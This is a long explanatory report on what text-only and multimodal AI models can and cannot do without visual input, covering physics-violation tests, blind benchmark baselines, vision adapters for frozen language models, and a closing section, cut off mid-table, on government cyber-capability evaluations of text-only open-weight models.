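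To test V-JEPA's grasp of physics, Garrido and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. They gave the model pairs of nearly identical videos, one of which broke a physical rule. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. The model repeatedly predicted the vectors for the next frames from the previous frames, and the researchers recorded the error each time. V-JEPA got a pair right if its error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

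V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, a broader simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all scored only marginally higher than untrained networks.

In a more detailed evaluation, a smaller version of V-JEPA did significantly better than untrained networks on tests of whether objects continue to exist, keep their shape and need support, but not on tests of whether they keep their colour, pass through one another or move when hit. Some of these failures may come from the model's short memory of three or four seconds. Two of the InfLevel tests required information from an earlier event that the model could not retain.

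The language models' low scores are harder to interpret because they took a different test. They had to state in words which video was impossible, and the researchers counted refusals to choose, which made up 10–15% of Gemini's answers, as errors. A language model might represent the violation without reporting it, although the researchers found that the probabilities behind Qwen2-VL's answers were often close to 50–50. These models are old now, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do. Still, accepting video and being trained on far more data than V-JEPA was did not guarantee success on a task that seems simple to people.

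A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique how-to footage, repeated many times, still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. A version trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored close to chance, so the choice of examples mattered a great deal, as it did with the taxi routes.

Detecting an impossible event is also much easier than making something happen. V-JEPA predicts only as an observer and cannot take actions into account. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system may need to interact with objects to learn how they affect one another. Meta's successor model, V-JEPA 2 (2025), extends the approach to planning. In principle, a robot can use such a model to predict the representation that would follow each possible action, then choose the action whose predicted representation is closest to that of a goal image.

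### Video generators and the laws of physics

Some researchers describe video generators such as Sora and Veo as world models because falls, pours and collisions usually look convincing in their videos. Garrido and colleagues were sceptical in 2025, citing *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, as part of the evidence that even leading models still had difficulty understanding physics.

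*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that video generators learn regularities that correlate with physical behaviour, but do not apply physical laws as constraints on every video. The survey leaves open whether a model can learn how an environment works from video alone or needs to act in it.

The prompt can also give away the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a user asks for a video of an apple falling from a tree, the apple may fall because the prompt specifies it. A fairer test would show a model the opening frames and leave the outcome out of the prompt.

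Scoring can also be too coarse to show whether a model has learned a law. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it appears to obey. Its example of a gravity violation is an object that floats, so a kettle that falls from a shelf at half the correct acceleration might still get the point. To find out whether a generator has learned the law, researchers would have to measure the motion at heights and speeds outside the range of its training videos.

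### Modality or training objective

None of these experiments isolates the effect of input modality. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both learned from video, yet only V-JEPA did well, which suggests that the training objective matters, although their training videos also differed. The multimodal language models differ from V-JEPA in objective, size, training data and the form of the test, and any of these could explain their low scores.

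Beckmann and colleagues tested the effect of the objective more cleanly by training two transformers of the same size on random walks through Manhattan. One only predicted the next turn, while the other also predicted its own next internal state, an objective loosely similar to V-JEPA's. A probe that predicts where each street leads was right 82% of the time for the first model and 95% for the second. Navigation improved much less, with success on routes with detours rising from 77.5% to 78.5%.

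Changing the training routes had a far larger effect. In two larger, identically designed transformers, the same probe was right 12% of the time for the model trained on altered shortest paths and 89% for the one trained on random walks, though the second model also had about three times as much data. The best-supported explanation for sequences is that the variety of the examples matters most and the objective matters somewhat. The objective is a plausible but unestablished explanation for the video results.

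Researchers could separate the effect of modality from the effect of the training objective by simulating one small world, such as blocks sliding and colliding on a table, and recording each event both as video and as a written log of coordinates. They would train four models of the same size on the same events, two on the video and two on the log. In each pair, one model would predict the next input directly and the other would predict a representation of it. Researchers would then test all four on the same physically impossible events, and after that on blocks heavier and faster than any in training.

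If the objective explains V-JEPA's success, the two models that predict representations should do best, whether they were trained on video or on the log, but if modality explains it, the two video models should do best. The log would have to record everything visible in the video that affects the blocks' motion, because otherwise the video models might do better only because they had more information. Training a fifth model on ordinary descriptions that people wrote after watching the same events would show how much information about the system is lost when people choose what to describe.

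## Tests that give the same problem as text and as an image

Researchers can also compare formats without training new models. They give a trained vision-language model a question with its picture, then the same question with no picture or with a text version of the picture. The difference in score is how much the model loses on that test when its inputs are restricted at run time.

Three things can produce or hide a difference in scores between the text and image versions. The text may lack information that the picture contains, as when a user asks which burner is lit but sends no photograph. The model may read one format poorly and fail even when the input contains everything it needs. Or the benchmark may leak the answer through its wording or answer options, so that removing the picture lowers scores only slightly on a task that seems to require vision.

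### Questions without their pictures

A blind baseline is a model's score on questions about images when it doesn't receive the images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) drew attention to these baselines by showing that many benchmark questions could be answered without their images, and that some test questions had leaked into training data. It also introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that excludes any that language models could answer without the images.

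*DatBench* (DatologyAI team, 2026) tested 27 models on 33 datasets without the images and found three kinds of question they could still answer. Some need only general knowledge, such as how many stages a mosquito goes through. Others ask about something that nearly always looks the same, such as the colour of a toilet. The rest state the whole problem in words, such as how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30.

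A model can also be right by luck. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c},$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the model's accuracy without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A small model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which has mathematics problems with diagrams. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%. The two benchmarks had looked equally easy to answer blind, but the image mattered much more on BLINK.

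The correction also changes the results of *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which found that four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy when tested without images on six benchmarks. On a four-option version of MMMU Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of questions correctly without images and 76.0% with them. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing lowers the ratio from 0.63 to (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25), or 0.45. The model still achieved nearly half of its above-chance accuracy without the images.

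A high blind score can come from knowledge or from a flaw in the test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes distinguishing the two by training a model on the text of some of a benchmark's questions and answers, then testing it blind on the rest. This training raised a small model's blind score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. If most kitchens had two windows, for example, a model could learn to answer "two". The same method barely helped on MMMU, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images. Knowledge of the subjects probably explains more of that score than patterns in the answers do.

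Asadi and colleagues produced an extreme case of the second kind by training a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This result does not show that the model can diagnose a patient from a question alone.

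### How many questions need no image

The latest large audit, *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks, most of them designed to test whether a model can combine several images. After an initial filter, two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each question from the text alone and again with the images, and a person resolved their disagreements. The text alone was enough to answer 3.0% of the questions, and a single image was enough for another 21.2%. Withholding some of the images may therefore lower a model's score much less than a benchmark's design suggests.

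Other audits report far higher shares, largely because they use looser criteria. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) counts a question if any of five models answers it correctly without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) counts a question if three models' average accuracy on it is exactly the same with and without the image.

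| Audit | When a question counts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | The audit judges the text sufficient | 3.0% |
| Degtiarev and colleagues | Three models gain nothing, on average, from the image | 20.2% of MMStar |
| *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* | At least one of five models is right without the image | 46.1% |
| DatologyAI team | Enough of 27 models are right without the image (one is enough for most open-ended questions) | 72% of general questions |
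| Asadi and colleagues | At least one of three models is right without the image | 75% of MMMU Pro |

The largest figures need the most caution, because much of the 75% figure could be luck. If three models guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of them (1 − 0.75³). Each model alone, however, did much better than chance.

To estimate the effect of chance, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the results from runs without images among the questions many times. They found that 17.0% of questions would show no gain from the image by chance. The actual share was only 3.2 points higher, which suggests that MMStar's developers removed most of the questions that didn't need images. The difference was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), and absent from coarse perception. Most of the 303 questions that showed no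 gain still weren't answerable from text. All three models were wrong on 164 of them both with and without the image, and all three were right without it on only 26.

Blind scores also depend on how a model reacts to a missing image. On MMStar, GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of questions without images and 10.3% with them. Such refusals lower the blind score even if the model could have answered. Asadi and colleagues found the opposite problem in other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When asked 200 questions about missing images, these models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. If the kitchen photograph failed to upload, a model that does this might describe a stove and say it was safe.

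When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on three benchmarks. A blind baseline that includes this instruction may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer from the text alone.

### The same content in two notations

To compare how well a model reads text and images, researchers need two versions of a problem with the same content. Blind tests can't make this comparison because they remove information. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses four subjects that already have both a written and a graphical notation. A chess position, for example, can be a picture of a board or a line of letters and numbers. Tang, Jiao and colleagues tested 21 models on 3,200 four-option questions. The table gives the percentage correct for two of the best models.

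| Subject | Text and image versions | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Position string, board | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Chemistry | Molecule string, structural diagram | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Music | Letter notation, sheet music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Graphs | Table of connections, drawn network | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 |
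| All | | 80.4 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 57.8 |

For these problems, withholding the image and supplying the text would usually raise the score. The information is nearly the same in both versions, so the gap mostly reflects how well the models read each one. (The chess string also records a few facts that the board doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle, but Tang and colleagues say this rarely matters.)

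GPT-5 gave the same answer to both versions of a question 62.7% of the time. If its successes and mistakes in the two formats were unrelated, we would expect about 53%. Solving a problem in one format was therefore a fairly weak predictor of solving it in the other.

Tang and colleagues found reading errors with both text and images. Tokenizers often split a molecule's string into meaningless pieces, or merge two neighbouring pawns, written "PP", into one token. But giving each chess piece its own token barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score (54.2% before and 54.0% after), perhaps because the model had learned from the usual tokens. In drawings of networks, models often reported nonexistent connections where the border between two image patches fell near a point where lines crossed.

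*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) isolates the reading problem even more closely because both versions are images. It tested three models on transcribing 15 grids, each 15 cells wide, drawn once with typed symbols and once with plain filled squares. The models' F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the filled cells and adds few false ones, were 34 to 54 points lower for the squares. Putting text labels inside the squares recovered much of the loss for Claude Opus and Gemini 3, but not for ChatGPT 5.2. The sample is small, but the gaps are too large to dismiss, and neither missing information nor a leaked answer can explain them.

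### Puzzles as numbers and as colours

SpatialEval, a 2024 benchmark, compared text and image versions of spatial problems. ARC puzzles allow a finer comparison because solving one takes two steps. Given a few pairs of coloured grids, a model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Researchers usually write the grids as numbers, with one number per colour, so an L shape might be [[0,4,0],[0,4,0],[0,4,4]]. Cells that touch vertically in the picture are then three numbers apart in the text, or 30 apart in a grid 30 cells wide. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) nevertheless found that GPT-4o did best on 100 such puzzles when it received only the numbers.

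Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, tested finding a puzzle's rule separately from applying it. When OpenAI's o4-mini applied rules to numbers, it solved 42.5% of puzzles using rules it had found from numbers and 45.5% using rules it had found from pictures. When it applied the same picture-derived rules to pictures instead, its score fell to 25.0%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with lower scores.

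Pictures apparently help a model notice a rotation or a symmetry, but they make it harder to identify the exact value of each cell. Without pictures, o4-mini would lose about 3 points, but it would lose far more if it had to use them throughout. These models are old, and newer ones may read grids better, though an extra picture can still hurt a more recent model. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of spatial puzzles from text, but only 2.8% when it also received pictures of them.

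### Counting shapes from code

Singh and colleagues also used their shape-drawing programs for a task that favours pictures. A model has to count the rectangles and the trapeziums from either the code or the finished drawing. One of their items has eight lines, given here in the program's order with rounded coordinates:

1. (109, 159) to (118, 216)
2. (60, 154) to (109, 159)
3. (1, 0) to (79, 2)
4. (79, 2) to (78, 54)
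5. (118, 216) to (40, 208)
6. (40, 208) to (60, 154)
7. (78, 54) to (0, 52)
8. (0, 52) to (1, 0)

A person looking at the drawing can see at once that it contains one rectangle and one trapezium. Working this out from the code takes more steps. Matching the endpoints shows that lines 3, 4, 7 and 8 form one closed shape, and lines 1, 2, 5 and 6 form another. In the first shape, line 3 runs 78.0 across and 1.5 down, and line 4 runs −1.0 across and 52.0 down. Their dot product is 78.0 × (−1.0) + 1.5 × 52.0 = 0, so the lines meet at a right angle. The opposite sides are also parallel, so the shape is a rectangle. In the second shape, lines 2 and 5 are parallel but lines 1 and 6 are not, so it is a trapezium.

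The Qwen2.5 and Pixtral vision-language models did far better with the drawing than with the code, although the code contains everything in the drawing. With the code, they did no better than the text-only models their developers built them from. They still did worse with the code when they could write out their reasoning, which helped them count the shapes but not tell rectangles from trapeziums.

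Learning to answer questions about pictures did not teach these models to work out what a described picture would look like. This may not be true of every model design, because a 3-billion-parameter model trained with images from the start showed a small, uncertain advantage on other text-only spatial tasks.

Singh and colleagues then tried to teach this skill to a small Qwen2.5 model. They gave one copy the drawing and another the code, and trained the second to produce the same internal vectors as the first, without giving it the task or the correct counts. Its counts from code became substantially more accurate, even for drawings with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on no more than four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples.

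This shows that the original model had not reached the limit of what it could do with the code. It is weaker evidence that the visual vectors caused the improvement, because the second copy was also trained on thousands of similar programs. Training a third copy on the same programs without visual vectors would help separate the two effects.

### Screens as text for computer-use agents

For an agent that operates a computer, the text version of a screen is the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, menus and other elements that software provides for screen readers and similar aids. On a recipe website, it might list a heading called "Ingredients" and a button called "Save", with their positions. For a photograph of a kitchen, it might contain only the site author's description, if there is one.

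OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop, and several of its successors let researchers choose what the agent receives. *ScienceBoard* (2025), which tests agents on scientific software, offers the accessibility tree alone for text-only models. But screenshots have become the usual choice. *RiOSWorld* (2025) gives agents only screenshots because they were generally sufficient in preliminary tests. *OS-Omni* (2026) supports screenshots, accessibility trees or both, but its main protocol uses screenshots alone.

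The main scores on these two benchmarks therefore don't show how much images help a current agent. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with the screenshot, with the tree and with both.

*OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that including the accessibility tree can add thousands of tokens to every step, and that generating it is slow for programs with many elements, such as LibreOffice. Adding the tree to a screenshot reduced the number of steps in some applications but increased it in Chrome and Visual Studio Code.

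*Tactile* (2026) warns that real applications often provide incomplete, outdated or misleading trees, so it has agents use the tree first, then text recognised in the screenshot, and other visual information only as a fallback. An agent that fails with a flawed tree may lack the information it needs, while one that clicks the wrong place on a complete screenshot has probably misread it.

OS-Omni can also give agents the text output of a command line. Some computer tasks, such as moving files or running programs, can be done there, so an agent may lose little on them when a developer withholds screenshots.

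### Which tasks lose most

Withholding images lowers accuracy most when the answer is a fact about a particular scene. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, including the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, so an average over many benchmarks is a poor guide to any one task. *Same Reward, Different Skills* found a similar contrast within single models. Without images, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions, and InternVL3-9B kept about half, but both scored zero on a task that required locating things in an image.

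Even the strongest recent models can't avoid this loss. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 522 visual tasks without the images or videos. The model passed only four on all three attempts, and 67 at least once. One question asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model answered that the director was too far away, which happened to be right, but the question included no information about how far apart they were.

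A description can replace the image only if it includes the relevant fact. *MindCube* (2025) tests whether models can work out the layout of a space from a few views. Replacing the images with captions lowered the scores notably, and brief captions lowered them most. A caption such as "a kettle on a gas stove and a tea towel nearby" leaves out which side the towel is on and how close it hangs to the flame. The text-only model in *Be My Eyes* had an advantage because it could ask its describer for the missing detail.

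## Adding perception to a finished text-only model

Leaving images out of training limits a model only until someone adds them. That could take years if adding them costs as much as the original training, or happen soon after the model's release if it costs a few thousand dollars.

### How an adapter works

The cheapest form of late fusion trains only the small adapter between an existing image encoder and the language model. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole system as

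$$Z = P(E(x)), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $E$ the encoder and $P$ the adapter. The language model $f$ receives the adapter's output $Z$ along with the question's token embeddings. During training, the program calculates how each number in $Z$ would have to change to make the correct answer more likely, and adjusts the adapter to produce that change.

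This calculation runs backwards through the language model but does not change its weights, so the model processes text-only input exactly as it did before. It can start answering questions about photographs of kettles without any change in how it represents the word "kettle" in a sentence. A gain in capability is therefore not evidence of a change in representation. Many developers add a later stage that also trains the language model, which can change both its capabilities and its representations.

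Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) showed in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* that the adapter can be a single linear map. They used one to connect image encoders to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it to produce captions. For CLIP's encoder, the map converts vectors of 3,072 numbers into vectors of 4,096, so it has about 12.6 million weights, or 0.2% as many as GPT-J. On captioning and questions about images, the combined system was competitive with MAGMA, a similar system whose training also changes the encoder and adds trained parts inside the language model.

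The encoder's training mattered more. CLIP had learned from full captions, a second encoder from category labels, and a third, BEIT, from images alone. All three conveyed properties such as an animal's size to GPT-J, but with BEIT, GPT-J often named a related animal, such as an elephant instead of a hippo. Murphy and Brostow later found something similar: image classifiers matched the word directions of language models, while encoders trained only on images did not. So a text-only model can accept visual information through a very simple map, but the map works best when the encoder's training included language.

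Captions can overstate how much visual information reaches the language model. Merullo and colleagues warn that if GPT-J recognises a beach, it may also mention a sandcastle simply because the two words often occur together.

### What it costs

LLaVA-1.5 was an influential early system of this kind. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) reports that its adapter was trained on 558,000 image-text pairs, while *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives the number as 595,000. A second stage of training used instructions.

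*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* describes a much larger open project, built on Qwen3 language models. Its developers trained only the adapter at first. They then trained every weight, starting with 85 million captioned images and moving on to 22 million instruction examples plus another public collection. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the caption stage took 128 GPUs 3.7 days, or about 11,400 GPU-hours. The developers put the compute budget at $16,000. The model beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a similarly sized model from a commercial developer, on 18 of 27 benchmarks.

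Lee and colleagues tested whether the cheaper method, with the language model frozen, still works for very large models. They took the encoder from Kimi K2.6, a vision-language model, and trained an adapter of about 50 million parameters to connect it to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion. The training had two parts:

- The adapter first learned from 131,072 conversations about images from public sources. Another vision-language model, Kimi K3, had written the conversations.
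- It then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. The tasks were 16,384 competition mathematics problems that the researchers had turned into pictures, so the model could solve them only by reading the image.

They did the same for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, with some differences in the set-up. The table gives the percentage correct with and without the images. Some tasks in BLINK, the perception test, require comparing several images.

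| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, no image | GLM-5.2, image | Nemotron, no image | Nemotron, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

An adapter for the newer GLM-5.3 raised its MMMU-Pro score from 41.9% to 62.9%. All the study's experiments, which covered seven language models, took about 5,860 GPU-hours, or about $18,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour, not counting preliminary and failed runs. The researchers work at Baseten, which sells model hosting. Most results come from a single training run, but the gains on MMMU-Pro are too large to be chance.

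The price is low partly because other developers had already built the hard parts. The project needed a good encoder, a vision-language model to write the training conversations, and enough hardware to run GLM-5.2, whose weights alone take up about 743 gigabytes at one byte each. The encoder and the vision-language model are now easy to get, while the hardware is an obstacle for a hobbyist but not for a company.

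### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, chose a method that needed far more computation. Willison (2026) notes in *Kimi K2.5*, a post on his weblog, that the company's K2 models accepted only text until K2.5 added images in January 2026. According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) by the Kimi Team, the developers started from a version of K2 that had almost finished its training on 15 trillion tokens of text. They trained an image and video encoder on about 1 trillion tokens, briefly trained an adapter, and then trained the encoder and language model together on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual data. They call the result a native multimodal model, although it began as a nearly complete text-only one. This may be why other researchers disagree about how to classify it.

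K2.5 scored 78.5% on MMMU-Pro and 78.9% on BLINK. GLM-5.2 with its adapter averaged about 44% on BLINK if the two groups of tasks are pooled. The language models and test settings differ, so the BLINK gap is only a rough guide to how much the extra training improved performance. The 15 trillion tokens also included a lot of new text and code, so they weren't all needed to add vision.

The developers also tested the effect of adding images late. They trained smaller-scale comparison runs with the same total amounts of text and visual data, but introduced the visual data at the start, halfway through, or after 80% of training. Visual reasoning scores were 43.8, 40.7 and 39.0 respectively, and scores for reading text in images were 65.7, 64.1 and 61.5. The runs that introduced visual data later also used a higher proportion of it from that point on, so timing may not explain the whole difference.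 The models that started late scored a few points lower but still learned to use images.

After pretraining, the developers fine-tuned K2.5 on text-only example answers in which the model handled images by writing code, for instance to separate an object from its background and count its pixels. This was enough to activate visual reasoning, and the skills carried over to locating objects, counting them and reading text in images. In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning that included visual examples worked much worse, possibly because the available visual examples were poor.

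K2.5 had already trained on an enormous amount of visual data, which *Kimi K2.5* gives as the likely reason that text-only fine-tuning worked. The result therefore doesn't show that text can teach a model to process images. The fine-tuned model sometimes ignored an image it needed, and the developers corrected this with reinforcement learning on tasks that require the image, such as counting objects and reading charts.

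After that visual training, the model scored higher on three text-only tests. Its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam; from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions; and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, which uses long documents. The developers suggest that practice at extracting information from images made the model better calibrated on similar text questions. But they don't report a comparison with the same amount of reinforcement learning on text, so the gains could come from additional training of any kind. There is better evidence that learning to use images did not damage these text skills.

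### What text prepares in advance

If adapters are so small, most of the finished system's abilities must come from the encoder and the language model. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which abilities come from each. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, then added images to each model in the same way. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens.

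Models trained on more code, mathematics and science did better on visual tasks that involve reasoning, and they kept improving until such text made up about 75% of the training mixture. Text describing how things look helped at first, but adding more soon made little difference. The best of 24 mixtures had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The pattern for reasoning was nearly the same with three different image encoders, but results for perception, such as recognising objects or reading a chart, varied between encoders.

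Han and colleagues also removed examples from the image training. Removing examples that exercise perception lowered scores most on general visual questions and on reading charts and text, while removing examples that exercise reasoning did little harm. They conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from text, and perception mainly from the encoder and the image data. However, there were 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so part of the larger drop may come from removing more data.

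The text mixture also had a modest effect, with average scores ranging from 30.7% to 32.7% across the 24 mixtures. In a larger test of two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, the model trained on more reasoning text scored 38.6% and the one trained on a mixture designed for language tasks scored 37.3%. Some of what counts as visual reasoning may not need the image. When the researchers first trained these two models on the visual questions without the pictures, their later scores on knowledge questions rose by about 2 points, but their scores on charts and text in images fell.

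The results for frozen models support the same division more strongly. With the same encoder and training method, Lee and colleagues found that MMMU-Pro scores rose from 31.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 45.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one, then levelled off at 32 billion. GLM-5.2 scored 56.8%. On BLINK's single-image tasks, all of these models scored between 44% and 53%, not far above guessing. Better language models used the encoder's output much more effectively but could not recover visual information missing from it. Every improvement in a text-only model's reasoning therefore also improves the vision-language model that someone could later build from it.

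### Skills that stay weak

With the adapter, images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points on spatial relations and 20.2 on judging which of two points is closer, but by only 4.1 on locating objects precisely. On judging how much light two surfaces reflect, the model did 14.1 percentage points worse with the image than without it.

GLM-5.2 failed most clearly at comparing images. The pictures raised its score on these tasks by only 1.8 points, and it gave no readable answer to 44.5% of the questions. Its adapter had been trained only on single images. Lee and colleagues conclude that abilities missing from the training data do not emerge at any model size, but Nemotron's gain of 8.8 points on the same tasks suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

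Such weaknesses may not last, because a little more training reduces many of them. The researchers trained the adapter further on 1,000 examples of one skill at a time and tested it on the corresponding BLINK task, with each question's images combined into one. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding the same point in two pictures, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging which pictures look alike. It rose less on reflectance, from 27.6% to 35.8%, and on counting, from 40.0% to 45.8%.

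Poor image quality can also cancel the benefit. Moderate noise or brightening did not clearly lower GLM-5.3's score on MMMU-Pro, but very heavy noise lowered it to about 41%, roughly what the model scored with no image.

Much more visual training doesn't remove every weakness. K2.5 scored 92.3% on a test of reading text in images, but 36.5% on BabyVision and 9% on ZeroBench, two perception tests. Other leading models of the time also did poorly, scoring at most 49.7% on BabyVision, so these failures aren't specific to models that received images late. Newer models may do better.

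### Descriptions instead of training

A person or a captioning program can also describe the scene to a text-only model, which requires no training. Merullo and colleagues cite several systems from 2022 that worked this way. On exam questions, descriptions can be about as useful as an adapter. GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro with an adapter, close to what DeepSeek-R1, a much older model, scored with a describer. The comparison is loose because the describer gave the final answer and could use what it saw in the image.

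An adapter passes on far more detail than an ordinary caption, which may leave out how close a towel hangs to a flame. A caption might have 30 words, while the encoder used for GLM-5.2 can turn a small photograph into a 14 × 16 grid of 224 vectors, each with thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the adapter to keep the information that helps the model answer.

Follow-up questions can recover some of that detail, but if the describer wrongly reports that the burner is off, the text-only model has nothing to check the report against. Questions also take time, which matters much more with a pan about to boil over than with a photograph.

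Code offers another substitute, because the programs that K2.5 wrote to measure objects return numbers that a text-only model could also read. If such a model can run code on an image file, it could find the position of the brightest blue pixels without receiving the image as input. It is less certain that it could recognize those pixels as a gas flame, because it would lack the visual training that K2.5 had to help it interpret such results.

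### Open weights and hosted models

The way a developer releases a model determines who can add an encoder to it. If the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can download the model, calculate how its errors depend on its inputs and train an adapter. Baseten's researchers did this with GLM-5.2, which they had not developed.

*MindVL* (2025) describes a similar project with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a language model with 671 billion parameters. The MindVL team connected an encoder from Qwen2.5-VL to the model, trained only the adapter on 16 billion tokens, then trained all the weights on another 80 billion and fine-tuned the model on 12 billion more. The total of 108 billion tokens is less than 1% of what K2.5's joint training used. Once a model's weights are public, its original developer has no technical way to prevent such additions.

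Users of a hosted model send inputs through the provider's interface and never receive the weights, so they can't insert an encoder's vectors into the sequence or train an adapter. The provider therefore decides whether the model accepts images. That decision can change quickly. Moonshot AI released K2, a text-only model, in July 2025 and K2.5, which accepts images, about six months later.

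## Dangerous-capability tests of systems without perception

Whether developers can keep images from a model matters less if it is already dangerous without them. Developers and governments test models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or working with dangerous pathogens. If a lack of perception limited these abilities, the best text-only models should do badly on the tests.

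### Two text-only models in cyber tests

The clearest public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Neither model accepts images. Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.2*, lists text as the only input and output. DeepSeek (2026) lists text as the only modality in its V4 model card. SemiAnalysis lists the same for V4-Pro and notes that a separate, experimental version of the smaller V4 Flash accepts images.

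According to these documents, both models accept only text. They were probably trained only on text too, but the documents don't confirm this. DeepSeek's card describes the training data only as public and licensed. Z.ai recommends GLM-5.2 for debugging phone apps using logs and screenshots, but the model can't take screenshots as input, so another program would presumably have to convert them to text first.

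AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 need ten or more years of experience. The second was a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

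For each open model, AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

| Open model | Comparable on narrow tasks | Comparable on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5, 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months earlier |

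AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months. Through most of 2025, the open models it tested had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

A gap in months shows when the leading closed models were at the same level, but not how far ahead they are now. AISI saw some of the biggest jumps it has ever recorded when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, so the lead can be large. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured it directly. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts that model's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, but the newer closed models scored far higher on some tests. The figures below are percentages.

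| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
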